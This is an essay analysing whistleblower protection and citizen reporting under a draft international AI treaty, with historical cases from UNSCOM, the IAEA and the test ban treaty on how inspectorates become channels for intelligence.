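Version 4 is the hardest case for any test of belief, because a skilled forger can fabricate reasonable grounds for it. He will study what a careful engineer would check, then give the delivery records the right letterhead and make the electricity bills add up. A better forgery is more reasonable to believe, so the test gives its firmest protection to people deceived by the most capable forgers.

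The accused state has a real complaint, because it has suffered the same false accusation as in version 5 and may have opened a sensitive site to inspectors for nothing. Its officials would understandably want to hold someone responsible, and they may suspect that she knew the accusation was false, which she cannot easily disprove.

But punishing her would achieve very little. The forger is out of reach and loses nothing if she goes to prison, and he may even be pleased that his rival has jailed one of its own engineers. The threat of prison would mostly affect honest people who receive genuine documents from a frightened colleague and cannot authenticate them. The inspectorate has laboratories, satellite pictures and the state's own declarations, so it is much better able to detect a forgery than she is.

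She should still have some responsibility for checking the records, or a forger could choose the most careless employee to deceive. Gawlik's case gives a workable measure, which is how much she was able to check. If the forged records describe the hall where she works every day, she can compare them with what she sees there, and she should lose protection if she doesn't. If they describe a site she has never visited, she may be unable to check anything. In either case she can easily tell the inspectorate which facts she saw for herself and who gave her the rest. If she conceals where the documents came from, that is a fair reason to doubt her good faith.

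### "Good faith" and "credible information" in the draft AI treaty

Article X of the draft superintelligence treaty, headed *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, would protect a person who "in good faith" provides "credible information" about a violation, but it defines neither term.

"Good faith" could mean that the reporter believed her report, which is a sensible condition, or that her motives were pure, which a hostile prosecutor would prefer. The United Nations rapporteur warned about this confusion in 2015. A treaty between countries with very different courts should not leave the choice between these meanings to whichever court tries her.

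"Credible information" causes a different problem because it describes the report, not the reporter's state of mind. It may mean information that a sensible person would have found believable at the time, which is close to the EU test. It may instead mean information that still looks believable after an investigation. Then the engineer in version 4 would lose her protection once the inspectors found nothing, however careful she had been. The draft does not specify who decides whether information is credible, and the first people to judge might be the prosecutors of the state she accused.

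The same phrase sets the threshold for a challenge inspection, which the treaty's technical body may conduct "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". The two thresholds should be different. Inspectors need fairly strong evidence before they enter a secret site, but a person who reports a reasonable suspicion should be protected even if the suspicion is too weak to justify an inspection. With one phrase for both, the accused government could use every decision not to inspect to argue that the report was not credible and that its author had no protection.

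Article X covers more people than the Strasbourg court's special protection for whistleblowers, which depends on a working relationship. The draft's wider coverage is useful because an engineer's wife may be the one who makes the report. But it also makes a clear standard of belief more important, because outsiders are more likely to rely on what somebody told them.

The United Nations Convention against Corruption offers a precedent for better wording, since it refers to people who report "in good faith and on reasonable grounds". It has 191 parties, as the HKS Student Policy Review notes, including the United States and China. The commitment is weak, because Article 33 only requires states to consider protecting these people, and the journal cites a United Nations estimate that 70 percent of parties lack sufficiently strong national laws. But the phrase would at least be familiar to the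 governments that matter most.

Drafters could keep the requirement of reasonable grounds and drop the requirement of good faith. Article X would then protect anyone who had reasonable grounds, given the information and access she had at the time, to believe that her report was true and concerned a violation. A second sentence could state that her motive and any hope of reward or asylum do not affect her protection.

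## Is it disloyal to report one's own country?

Suppose negotiators rewrite Article X so that it protects anyone who had reasonable grounds for her belief. The engineer then sends version 1 of her file, which is true, contains only the evidence needed and was entirely her own idea. Her government could concede all of this and still call her a traitor, because it objects to her telling outsiders at all. Written out as an argument, the objection is:

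1. Citizens owe loyalty to their state.
2. Telling outsiders a state's military or technical secrets harms it.
3. Only the state's own institutions may judge whether it has broken its word.
4. A citizen who reports her state to an outside body therefore betrays it, even if the report is true.

The German judges of 1931 reasoned in much the same way, and many governments still would. Most countries would treat it as espionage or treason if a citizen reported a violation to an international body, according to *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a report by specialists convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation.

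### What a citizen owes her state

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2015) asks what is wrong with leaking classified information to the public. She borrows Stephen Nathanson's account of patriotism as affection for one's country, identification with it, concern for its well-being and willingness to make sacrifices for it. Someone who leaks secrets can have all four of these attitudes. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013, President Obama denied that he was a patriot. Nathanson replied that Snowden had made a significant personal sacrifice and that there was so far no evidence of any motive except concern for his country.

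Delmas thinks Obama meant respect for the state's laws and institutions, while Nathanson meant an attitude towards a community. An engineer can love her country and still report it, so the loyalty objection has to be based on a duty to obey the state.

Many people who handle secrets have promised to keep them, but Delmas argues that the moral force of a promise depends partly on what was promised. A gangster who swears to conceal his boss's murders has no duty to stay silent. The engineer's promise plainly covers her employer's chip designs, but it is much harder to see how it could oblige her to help deceive countries to which her own state has made a promise.

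She has also benefited from her country's schools, courts and police, which her fellow citizens pay for and depend on. If she damages institutions that have served her well, those citizens can fairly ask her to explain herself. Youngjae Lee, in *Punishing Disloyalty?* (2012), concludes that various arguments for a duty not to be disloyal to one's country fail. The engineer can defend herself without going that far, by accepting that it is wrong to betray one's community without a good reason and then giving her reason. The duty is weaker for someone whose state routinely violates her basic rights.

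Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer, secretly worked for British intelligence from the 1970s until he escaped from Moscow in 1985. He had privileges that few Soviet citizens enjoyed, and he deceived his colleagues for years, so his spying needed justification. But his reports helped Western governments understand how frightened Soviet leaders were in the early 1980s. This probably made Soviet citizens safer too, which was a good enough reason to speak despite the loyalty he owed his country.

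### Harm to the government and harm to the country

A government that loses a secret project because someone reported it has suffered harm. The NTI group expected such a report to harm the accused country or its reputation. But the country's people are not necessarily worse off. If they joined the treaty because they feared an arms race, a hidden violation exposes them to that danger again, and their treaty partners may commit violations of their own when they find out.

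Portnoy argued that states which freely enter an agreement presumably think it serves their interests, and cited a study of arms agreements between 1919 and 1939. Parties had broken the agreements imposed on them, such as the Treaty of Versailles, but had mostly kept the ones they negotiated. The judges who convicted Ossietzky were defending a country that had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion. A government that helped to write an AI agreement can't claim that it was forced to sign.

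Weaker states, however, may have had little say in a treaty's text. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim debate citizen reporting from the standpoints of Malaysia, India and Egypt. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, the Indian contributor, writes that people in developing countries often see arms control as a tool of Western domination, and that intrusive foreign inspections recall the colonial era. In such a country, neighbours may despise someone who reports a violation even if their government signed the treaty. Rajagopalan proposes giving developing countries a larger part in drafting. The United States and China could expect the same resentment if they wrote an AI agreement between themselves and pressed everyone else to join.

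Governments also exaggerate the harm that disclosures do. Delmas gives the example of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971. Officials said the leak endangered American troops, but no evidence of this emerged. The lack of evidence should make people sceptical of such claims, but it is weaker support for doubt than it looks, because a government may also keep the damage secret. Henry Kissinger complained that the leak would undermine confidence in the government. Delmas replies that confidence is worth having only in institutions that deserve it. The same applies to a treaty partner, since other states gain nothing from trusting a government that is cheating them.

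The claim that reporting harms one's country is strongest when the report reveals more than it needs to. Portnoy thought that satellites and missile submarines had made much traditional military secrecy obsolete, because each superpower needed to know roughly what the other had. His argument doesn't apply well to AI. A rival who finds out the size of a data centre learns something useful, but one who obtains the chip designs in version 2 can start copying them.

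### Who may decide that a state has broken its word?

Even a harmless report might be wrong if the engineer had no right to make it. The political scientist Rahul Sagar discusses a similar problem in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Lawmakers and judges are supposed to supervise the executive's use of secrecy, but they lack the relevant information and often defer to the executive. Abuses therefore come to light more often through leaks to the press. Yet Sagar worries that an unelected leaker is in effect making decisions about national security. According to a review excerpted in *When are leaks legitimate?*, he also believes that journalists do not understand the wider situation well enough to publish secrets responsibly. An engineer who sees one hall of one building has an even narrower view.

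Sagar concludes that the public must tolerate unauthorised disclosures, because nothing else credibly checks the executive, but should treat them sceptically. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, notes that Sagar would also keep them illegal, and finds his recommendations too restrictive and too impractical. They would be a poor basis for a treaty channel, since anyone using it would have to commit a crime and hope that others tolerated it.

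Lee's related objection, as Delmas explains it, is that a state needs sole control of the forces and agencies that protect it, and traitors and spies usurp some of that control. He calls this "foreign relations vigilantism". Delmas thinks the description does not fit leakers who want to challenge how a government uses its power without weakening its defences. She calls what they do "political vigilantism", and considers it wrong unless something more important justifies it. In her view, the duty to respect state secrets is strongest in democracies, where citizens have collectively decided who holds which powers, and weak or absent under authoritarian rule. If she is right, the governments most likely to punish treaty whistleblowers are often the ones whose secrets they have the least duty to keep.

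These objections fit a leak to the press much better than a report under a treaty. When a state joins a treaty with an inspectorate, its own institutions agree to let an outside body check whether it complies. The engineer gives evidence to that body rather than judging her government herself, and the body can correct her if she has misunderstood what she saw. If parliament ratified the treaty, the official who secretly ordered the data centre is more of a vigilante than she is, because that order defied a commitment the state had made.

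The strength of this reply depends on what the state agreed to. A government that accepted inspections did not thereby agree to let its citizens send documents to the inspectors, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect citizens who do. Nor did the government agree to a system that passes every file to a rival. The reply is strongest when the treaty itself creates a channel for citizens' reports and each party writes that channel into national law.

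The NTI group points to a precedent for such laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make violations by their citizens a crime, so another treaty could require its members to make it legal for citizens to report violations. But the group thought legal protection would have to exclude classified information, because governments would reject anything else. That would defeat the purpose, because almost everything about a secret military data centre is likely to be classified. Excluding only the information a report doesn't need would meet the legitimate part of the governments' concern.

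At least one leader of a closed state publicly accepted the idea. In September 1960 a scientist asked Nikita Khrushchev whether he would agree to turn entire populations into an inspection force that reported disarmament violations to an international agency. Khrushchev said he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". He gave up nothing by saying this, because nobody had offered him a treaty to sign, and Soviet law still severely punished the disclosure of security secrets. But his answer shows that even a very secretive government could publicly describe such reporting as something other than treason. Portnoy concluded that the only accurate way to learn how governments would respond might be to propose it.

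### When there is nobody to tell at home

We might expect a loyal citizen to complain to her own authorities before telling anyone else. Delmas lists this as one of three conditions that normally justify a leak to the public. The government must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a programme that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless. She should also limit the harm by choosing recipients carefully and editing what she gives them.

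Official channels can fail. Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency, complained about its domestic surveillance to his superiors, to two inspectors general and to both intelligence committees of Congress. He later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped the charges just before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Delmas argues that Snowden had good reason to skip the official channels because he knew what had happened to people like Drake.

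Whether the engineer reports at home or abroad first should depend on who broke the treaty. If a contractor or a disobedient officer built the data centre, her government may be glad to learn of it and could close the site and inform its partners itself. Going abroad first would bypass institutions that work, and her fellow citizens could reasonably resent it. If the head of government ordered the project, a complaint at home would mainly warn the people responsible, who could move the chips before an inspector arrived. She often won't know which is true. A treaty should therefore encourage her to report to a domestic body only if that body is independent of the ministry she accuses and can act quickly. It should not take away her protection if she misjudges this.

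### Rotblat's loyalty to mankind

The replies so far accept that a citizen's first loyalty is to her country. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and then campaigned against it for decades, wanted to change that loyalty. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should make reporting violations both a right and a civic duty. Each party would write this into its own law, so that telling an international authority about a hidden bomb would no longer be treason. He argued that passing these laws would only confirm an agreement the government had already made on its citizens' behalf.

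Rotblat argued that technology alone could not verify nuclear disarmament. Catching 90 to 95 percent of violations is generally good enough for other weapons, but in a world without nuclear weapons, a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail everyone else. He therefore wanted people to monitor compliance too, in two ways. Ordinary citizens would report what they happened to learn. Organisations of scientists would keep registers of specialists and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing, or when a university recruited more young engineers than its stated project needed.

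Rotblat admitted that reporting one's own country carried "the taint of disloyalty". But he argued that people already have several loyalties, to family, profession and nation, and that new ones usually extend the old ones without replacing them. In his view, loyalty to a larger group takes precedence because the larger group gives its members more security, and people now need a loyalty to mankind because nuclear war threatens the whole species. He thought scientists were closest to having this loyalty because their work crosses borders.

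The argument has two weaknesses. Larger groups do not always come first, since few people think a mother should put her country before her child whenever the two conflict. Loyalty to mankind also does not distinguish a whistleblower from a spy. Rotblat's own list of people whom states had punished for putting humanitarian needs above national law included the Rosenbergs, an American couple whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiring to give atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Julius Rosenberg did spy for Moscow, and he may have thought he was serving humanity, but a government could not accept a reporting channel on the principle that anyone who thinks so may choose what to disclose and to whom.

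The engineer does better to claim more modest loyalties. She can say she is loyal to the law, which includes the treaty, and to fellow citizens whom her government has misled about whether it keeps its promises. Neither loyalty would justify briefing a foreign intelligence service or giving away chip designs.

A legal duty to report would also be too demanding for many people. An engineer who helped to build the illegal site arguably has a stronger moral duty to expose it than a passer-by. But hardly anyone has a duty to accept execution, torture or decades in prison, and a state that hides a violation is likely to punish those who reveal it. A right to report avoids this problem because people can choose whether to use it.

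Governments have not adopted even the right to report one's own country. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University, a "Rotblat clause" was proposed during the negotiation of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The negotiators did not agree to it, even though the nuclear-armed states, which had the most to hide, had stayed away from the talks.

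### If the rival cheated first

Sagar's concern about the big picture is strongest when a country violates the treaty in response to another country's violation. The engineer's government may have learned from a spy that a rival is training forbidden models, and may have built the data centre to avoid falling behind. It cannot accuse the rival openly without exposing its source. Her true report would then bring inspectors to her own country while the rival's project continued.

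This objection is serious because she cannot rule the possibility out, and the inspectorate may not know either. But it does not fully justify the secrecy. A state that believes a treaty has failed can usually withdraw from it or demand an inspection of the rival. If it cheats secretly instead, it also deceives every member that has kept the rules. Any violator can claim that the other side cheated first, so a channel that accepted this excuse without evidence would protect nobody.

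The inspectorate could reduce the unfairness by letting the accused government present evidence against the rival in confidence, and then investigating both sites together before announcing a finding. If the engineer knows something about the rival's conduct, she should include it in her report, and leaving it out would be a better reason to call her disloyal than making the report.

### Danger to colleagues and relatives

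A true report may also endanger people who had no part in the decision to break the treaty. A hostile state that learns the location of a hidden data centre might sabotage or bomb it while technicians are inside. The engineer's government might punish her relatives or arrest the colleagues who shared her office. These people can complain that she risked their safety without asking them.

Delmas's condition about limiting harm partly addresses this. The engineer can leave out names and staff schedules, which inspectors do not need to find a building. She should also consider what the recipient will probably do with her report, since a disclosure that nobody will act on endangers others for nothing. Gordievsky had reason to expect that Britain would use his information responsibly, while Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had no comparable reason to trust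 Stalin's government.

A whistleblower can judge an inspectorate by its record, including whether it has ever exposed a source. But she cannot ask her colleagues' permission without warning the people she means to report, so some of the risk will always fall on people who did not agree to it. If her family faces prison or worse and nobody can get them out of the country, it may be wrong for her to report even a serious violation. The draft superintelligence treaty offers asylum to relatives, which therefore answers a moral objection to reporting as well as a practical one.

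### Do open societies lose more?

A democracy may worry that its citizens will use the channel freely while a dictatorship's citizens keep quiet. The democracy would then face repeated inspections, and its rival would appear to have a clean record. The NTI group thought ingrained ideas of loyalty would discourage reporting in almost every country, but fear of reprisal might be the greater obstacle in less democratic ones. Rotblat agreed that the inspectorate would need to watch undemocratic countries more closely.

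Portnoy recorded the opposite view, held by some earlier writers, that the autocratic Soviet system would produce many more informers than the West. One of them, Bowen, observed that some scientists in every country feel they serve science more than any government. He expected a secret programme to contain at least a few such people, unless fear restrained them or the state had picked its scientists for fanatical patriotism. He thought such patriotism seldom went with creative ability. Portnoy added that Soviet citizens were used to taking part in law enforcement, through volunteer patrols and workplace courts.

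The history of Biopreparat only partly supports this view. Thousands of people worked in the programme, yet it broke the convention for fourteen years before Pasechnik defected. But they had no inspectorate to tell, so their silence does not show what they would have done with a safe channel.

The number of reports from each country may also matter less than it seems. Rotblat pointed out that an inspectorate needs only a few genuine reports to start an investigation. An open society already reveals much of the relevant information. Portnoy expected the Soviet Union to check American compliance mainly through budget requests, procurement contracts, debates in Congress and the press. A reporting channel would therefore add less to what outsiders know about a democracy than about a dictatorship, provided that someone in the dictatorship dares to use it. If nobody does, the democracy will face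 most of the inspections.

Closed and poorer countries have their own objections. The Princeton report notes that the private groups that analyse satellite images and other public data for signs of nuclear activity are mostly in the United States and Western Europe, and tend to look at countries their own political leaders already distrust. The NTI report says Chinese leaders believe that trust between states must start at the top, and fear that outsiders will turn citizens against the government. It adds that Chinese dissidents have fabricated or exaggerated scandals to damage the authorities. The NTI group thought many Chinese experts might still be willing to take part, even if mobilising the general public was unrealistic. A channel for people with direct knowledge of AI projects would suit those conditions better than an appeal to every citizen.

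### Would people report their own government?

If ordinary people thought it disloyal to report their own country, few would use a reporting channel. The main evidence on this comes from 1958, when the American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates surveyed people in the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and India. They asked people whether, if "someone in (name of country) was attempting to secretly make forbidden weapons", they would report it to the local office of a worldwide inspection organisation.

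According to Rotblat, at least half of those interviewed in every country said they would report their own country. Across the whole survey, men and women gave similar answers, but 84 percent of scientists and engineers were willing, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. Rotblat considered this difference significant because scientists and engineers are the most likely to know about a violation. However, they made up only about 1.5 percent of the sample.

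Portnoy noticed that the word "someone" creates a more basic problem. It is unclear how many people thought it might include their own government or a person acting with its authority. Someone who imagined a criminal gang or a private arms dealer could say yes without feeling any conflict of loyalty. The question also described an inspection office in the respondent's own country, which suggests that the government had allowed it to open, and it did not mention any punishment. The survey therefore shows that many people in six democracies liked the idea of reporting secret weapons through an approved channel, but not that they would defy their own state.

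A 1964 survey in Norway had a similar result. Portnoy reports that an "overwhelming percentage" favoured inspection by the people and were willing to cooperate personally, but doesn't give the wording of the question or a figure. Norway was also a small democracy without nuclear weapons, where few people could have expected to face the choice.

Later evidence is more mixed. American polls from 2013 and 2014, which Delmas cites, suggest that the public doubted that Snowden and Chelsea Manning were traitors but hesitated to call them heroes. Manning was a soldier who had leaked military and diplomatic files, and both she and Snowden had gone to the public rather than to an inspectorate. Rajagopalan doubts that citizens of developing countries would want to help verify arms treaties, and warns that Indians who did so might seem unpatriotic. Ibrahim Said Ibrahim, the Egyptian contributor to the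 same debate, thinks it would be very hard to persuade people in the Middle East to help, many of whom resent Israel's nuclear monopoly. He asks whether a campaign for citizen reporting might lead some of them to hide what they know.

Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, from Malaysia, is more hopeful about people with a professional stake. In 2004, investigators looked into a Malaysian engineering firm over parts for Libya's uranium programme, and Malaysia later passed a strict export law with heavy penalties. Engineers in that industry might report suspicious orders to protect their careers, whatever they think of disarmament. AI engineers could have similar reasons if working on a forbidden project exposed them to prosecution abroad. But they would be more willing to report an employer than their own government, which could imprison them.

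Rotblat suggested in 1993 that someone repeat the 1958 survey and include the former Soviet countries and states that wanted nuclear weapons. A version for an AI treaty would need a different question, which is whether respondents would report a violation their own government had ordered, even if they might go to prison and a rival might benefit.

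## How an inspectorate can become a source of intelligence

The inspectorate that receives a report partly determines how much a rival benefits from it. Even if the engineer is honest and careful and nobody is directing her, her file can still reach a foreign military planner.

Governments often lend staff to inspectorates, and a borrowed inspector may report to the government that pays him. States also supply tips and learn from how the inspectors respond. If a state passes on the location of a building and the inspectors then question the accused government about it, the state knows that the inspectors took the tip seriously. It can later use their finding to judge how good its own source was. An inspector's follow-up questions to a source can become instructions to collect more information. Surplus information kept on file can remain useful to spies for years.

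Somebody may also steal an inspectorate's files. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Russia denied this. An inspectorate that held insiders' reports on several countries' AI projects would be at least as attractive a target.

### The help UNSCOM accepted

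The best-documented case of inspectors becoming entangled with spies comes from Iraq. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments.

Iraq hid much of what it had, so the inspectors needed intelligence. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reports that their success depended on help such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. David Kay, who led early nuclear inspections, says in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that he doubts he would have found anything without such help. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane, but the United Nations had nobody who could interpret the pictures. Scott Ritter, an inspector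 and former American intelligence officer, took them to Israel with his chairman's permission. Israeli analysts explained what they knew about the buildings in exchange for seeing the American imagery.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan and described weapons that UNSCOM had missed and how Iraq was hiding them. UNSCOM then began to study the concealment. In 1996 its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved what he called "special collection missions", in which inspectors carried radio scanners around Iraq and recorded the coded messages of its security forces. According to a January 1999 *Washington Post* report, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Some contained warnings that inspectors were coming and orders to hide material. The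 transcripts arrived too late to help with that day's inspection, but they showed how the concealment worked.

The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for messages about one job would also hear messages about the other. Ekeus said he warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997.

UNSCOM also had little control over what its helpers did with the recordings. In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that the commission had been "denied access to the data collected by these missions", according to a memo quoted by Gellman in *UNSCOM colluded with US*. In the spring of 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic monitors that sent the messages by satellite to the National Security Agency, the US eavesdropping service. American officials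 said this was safer for the inspectors, but Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control.

Only UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian Richard Butler, and his American deputy could now see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the American agency sent partial ones. Officials in Washington said they passed on everything relevant to the inspections. UNSCOM could not check this, although the Americans once arranged a visit for its officials to look at the raw material.

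### What the United States admitted and what it did not

Ritter resigned in August 1998, saying that Washington and the Security Council were not supporting inspections. The spying story broke on 6 January 1999, three weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. Citing unnamed people close to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that Annan believed he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Annan's spokesman replied the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), that Annan's office had only rumours and "no evidence of any kind". Butler denied that UNSCOM had helped anyone spy.

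Within two days American officials had confirmed much of the story. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security forces' radio messages, and it had kept the material that did not concern weapons. Officials called this a by-product of the inspectors' mission (Lippman and Goshko 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). They also blamed Iraq for giving the same units both jobs (Arms Control Today, *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*). This part of the case is therefore established, though the officials denied that the purpose of the interception was to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

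A more serious allegation followed on 2 March. UNSCOM had wanted live pictures from its cameras at Iraqi factories, and the United States had built radio relays to carry them. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed American officials, reported that the technicians who built the relays also hid antennas in the equipment to pick up messages between Iraqi military commanders. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that, unlike the operation Washington had admitted, this one was unknown to UNSCOM and had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department would not comment. Ekeus called the operation a fatal lack of judgment, while Butler said only that it would have been wrong if it had happened.

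The claim that inspections helped to choose bombing targets is weaker. Ritter argued that bombs had hit sleeping quarters in a barracks that only his team could have described. Butler strongly doubted this, because the Pentagon had many other sources. William Arkin, an American military analyst, later wrote that Annan's office had hired him in 1998 to investigate UNSCOM. In a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel, Arkin concluded that the eavesdropping had served efforts to overthrow the regime and had produced very good information for targeting. His account supports Ritter's, but neither is proof. Ritter also suggested that CIA officers on an inspection team might have orchestrated a coup attempt in 1996, but CBS News noted that he did not prove all his claims.

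The revelations made it much harder to send UNSCOM back to Iraq, though they did not end its inspections. Iraq had banned those in August 1998 and stopped the monitoring of its factories in October, and the inspectors had left before the December bombing. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Iraq kept inspectors from both commissions out until November 2002. Kay, who had called the cooperation with intelligence agencies "a bargain with the devil", still thought that Iraq, rather than the United States, had undermined UNSCOM. Iraq's obstruction certainly came first, but its government had called the inspectors spies for years and could now point to an American admission.

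### How the successor was built

The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999), written by a panel of arms control experts, recommended that in future the UN employ more of the staff directly and that the relationship with intelligence providers be "one-way only". States could send information but would get none back.

UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) followed this advice. Most of the staff would be UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. Only the chairman and one office would receive intelligence from states, and the official in charge of that office would share sensitive material only with the chairman and people the chairman named.

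The plan left one gap by allowing the office to tell intelligence services what might be "of particular interest" to the inspectors. A service that learns which factory interests the inspectors may send its own agents there, so the inspectorate has in effect helped direct them. But banning all such conversations would have left the inspectors unable to ask for a satellite picture or clear up an ambiguous tip.

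Making the inspectorate independent also meant losing experienced staff. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. De Messieres, reporting a discussion at the Washington Institute, writes that some council members pressed the new chairman, Hans Blix, to keep experienced arms control professionals out to placate Iraq. A government that wants weak inspections can make the same demand and say it is meant to prevent espionage.

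### Tips from governments at the IAEA

The IAEA also accepts information that one state volunteers about another, which it calls third-party information. The agency's *Information collection and evaluation* describes this as a very small part of what it uses, after the inspected state's own declarations, inspection results and open sources such as commercial satellite images. The IAEA first validates a tip and then compares it with its other information. If something does not fit, it asks the accused state to explain. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers this cross-checking the main reason the system works and suggests similar checks for AI.

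Russia has complained for years that the method gives a few governments too much influence. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggested, partly on the basis of intelligence from member states, that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Russia, whose diplomats had been using the phrase "intelligence-driven" for several years, objected (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). At a symposium in October 2014, Russia warned that self-interested states could mislead the agency (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). The IAEA had already told its board that August that it was not introducing any new kind of information and would continue to review all information rigorously (IAEA, 2014).

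The small share of third-party information is only partly reassuring. An article in Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, argues that such information lay behind almost all the decisions in which the agency's board found a state in breach. Both claims could be true, since one tip about a secret site may matter more than thousands of routine declarations.

Asking the accused state to explain is fair but difficult. Iran has refused to answer some questions, saying they rested on papers fabricated by intelligence services. A state cannot properly answer an accusation without seeing the evidence, yet the evidence may reveal who supplied it. If inspectors showed the engineer's delivery records to her government, officials could look up who had access to them.

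### Iran's accusations against the agency

In June 2025 Iranian news outlets published documents that they said Iran's intelligence service had taken from Israel. The outlets said the documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. Iran has not proven this. The documents came from an intelligence service in conflict with both Israel and the IAEA, and no independent body authenticated them.

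Iran's other accusation was about the agency's public actions. At the end of May the agency had reported on undeclared nuclear work in Iran's past, and on 12 June its board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman accused the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, of making the agency a partner in the war. Grossi replied that military action was a political decision that had nothing to do with the agency's reports. He also said that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

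The dates are not in dispute, but they do not show that the agency worked for Israel. At least some of Israel's knowledge could more simply have come from the agency's regular reports to its member states, including Israel and the United States, on how much enriched uranium Iran had and what equipment was running at its declared sites. An attacker could use that information even if every inspector followed the rules. Any inspectorate that reports its findings to its members takes this risk, and Iran had more reason than most states to resent it once the bombing started.

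The effect on inspections was severe. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, the president signed the law on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left within days. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the deal void after UN sanctions returned later that month, and formally ended it in November. By then inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but not the bombed enrichment plants. They could no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

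### Why the test ban treaty leaves out spies

Inspectors could tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, but their visits also created chances to spy. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear test explosions. A member may request an inspection based on data from the treaty's own network of sensors, "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or both. The member must have obtained the technical information in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. A related provision also mentions respect for the sovereignty of states.

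China had pressed for limits of this kind. When it signed, it declared that it opposed using espionage or human intelligence to infringe on other countries' sovereignty in the name of verification. An agent who steals documents usually breaks the law of the country being spied on, while a satellite can photograph a test site without doing so. Other countries' scientists can also check a seismic record, but they may have to take an agent's word. If a spy's report could trigger an inspection, every government would have another reason to recruit spies.

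Under this rule, an engineer's letter could not support a request for an inspection by itself, because it is not technical information from a state's instruments. A state could only use the letter to decide where to point those instruments. This limit matters more for a hidden AI project, which may give off no distinctive signal, than for a nuclear test, which shakes the ground. An AI treaty could solve the problem by treating reports sent directly to the inspectorate as a separate kind of evidence. Calling whistleblowers national technical means, as Wasil and colleagues do, would revive the old argument about spies.

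Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* and found clauses protecting national technical means only in agreements between two states. They suggest that a multilateral AI treaty with such protection would be novel. But the test ban treaty forbids its many members to interfere with lawful national technical means. It has not yet entered into force, so nobody knows how well they would keep that promise.

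### Portnoy's plan to let the adversary check

In 1971 Portnoy proposed forwarding citizens' reports to the accused state's adversary, which went much further than accepting tips from a rival. Portnoy expected the adversary's satellite pictures and spies to resolve most reports. If a report still looked serious, the accused state would have to explain itself, supply documents and, if necessary, allow an inspection, with sanctions as the last step.

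The plan is practical because the adversary has the best intelligence and the strongest motive to look, so the authority would not need its own spy service. For a ban on missiles with several warheads, Portnoy suggested that borrowed UN staff could sort the letters. Each superpower would then check the reports about the other and raise the serious ones in their regular arms talks.

Portnoy saw the main objections himself. He worried that inspections could expose legitimate military secrets, and that letting a rival decide alone which reports deserved an inspection might cause endless disputes. He first answered that two states that had freely signed an agreement would want it to last, so neither would make unreasonable demands. He then admitted that international politics is not always so logical, and that one side might sincerely think an inspection essential while the other saw no purpose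 in it except espionage. He therefore wanted to start small.

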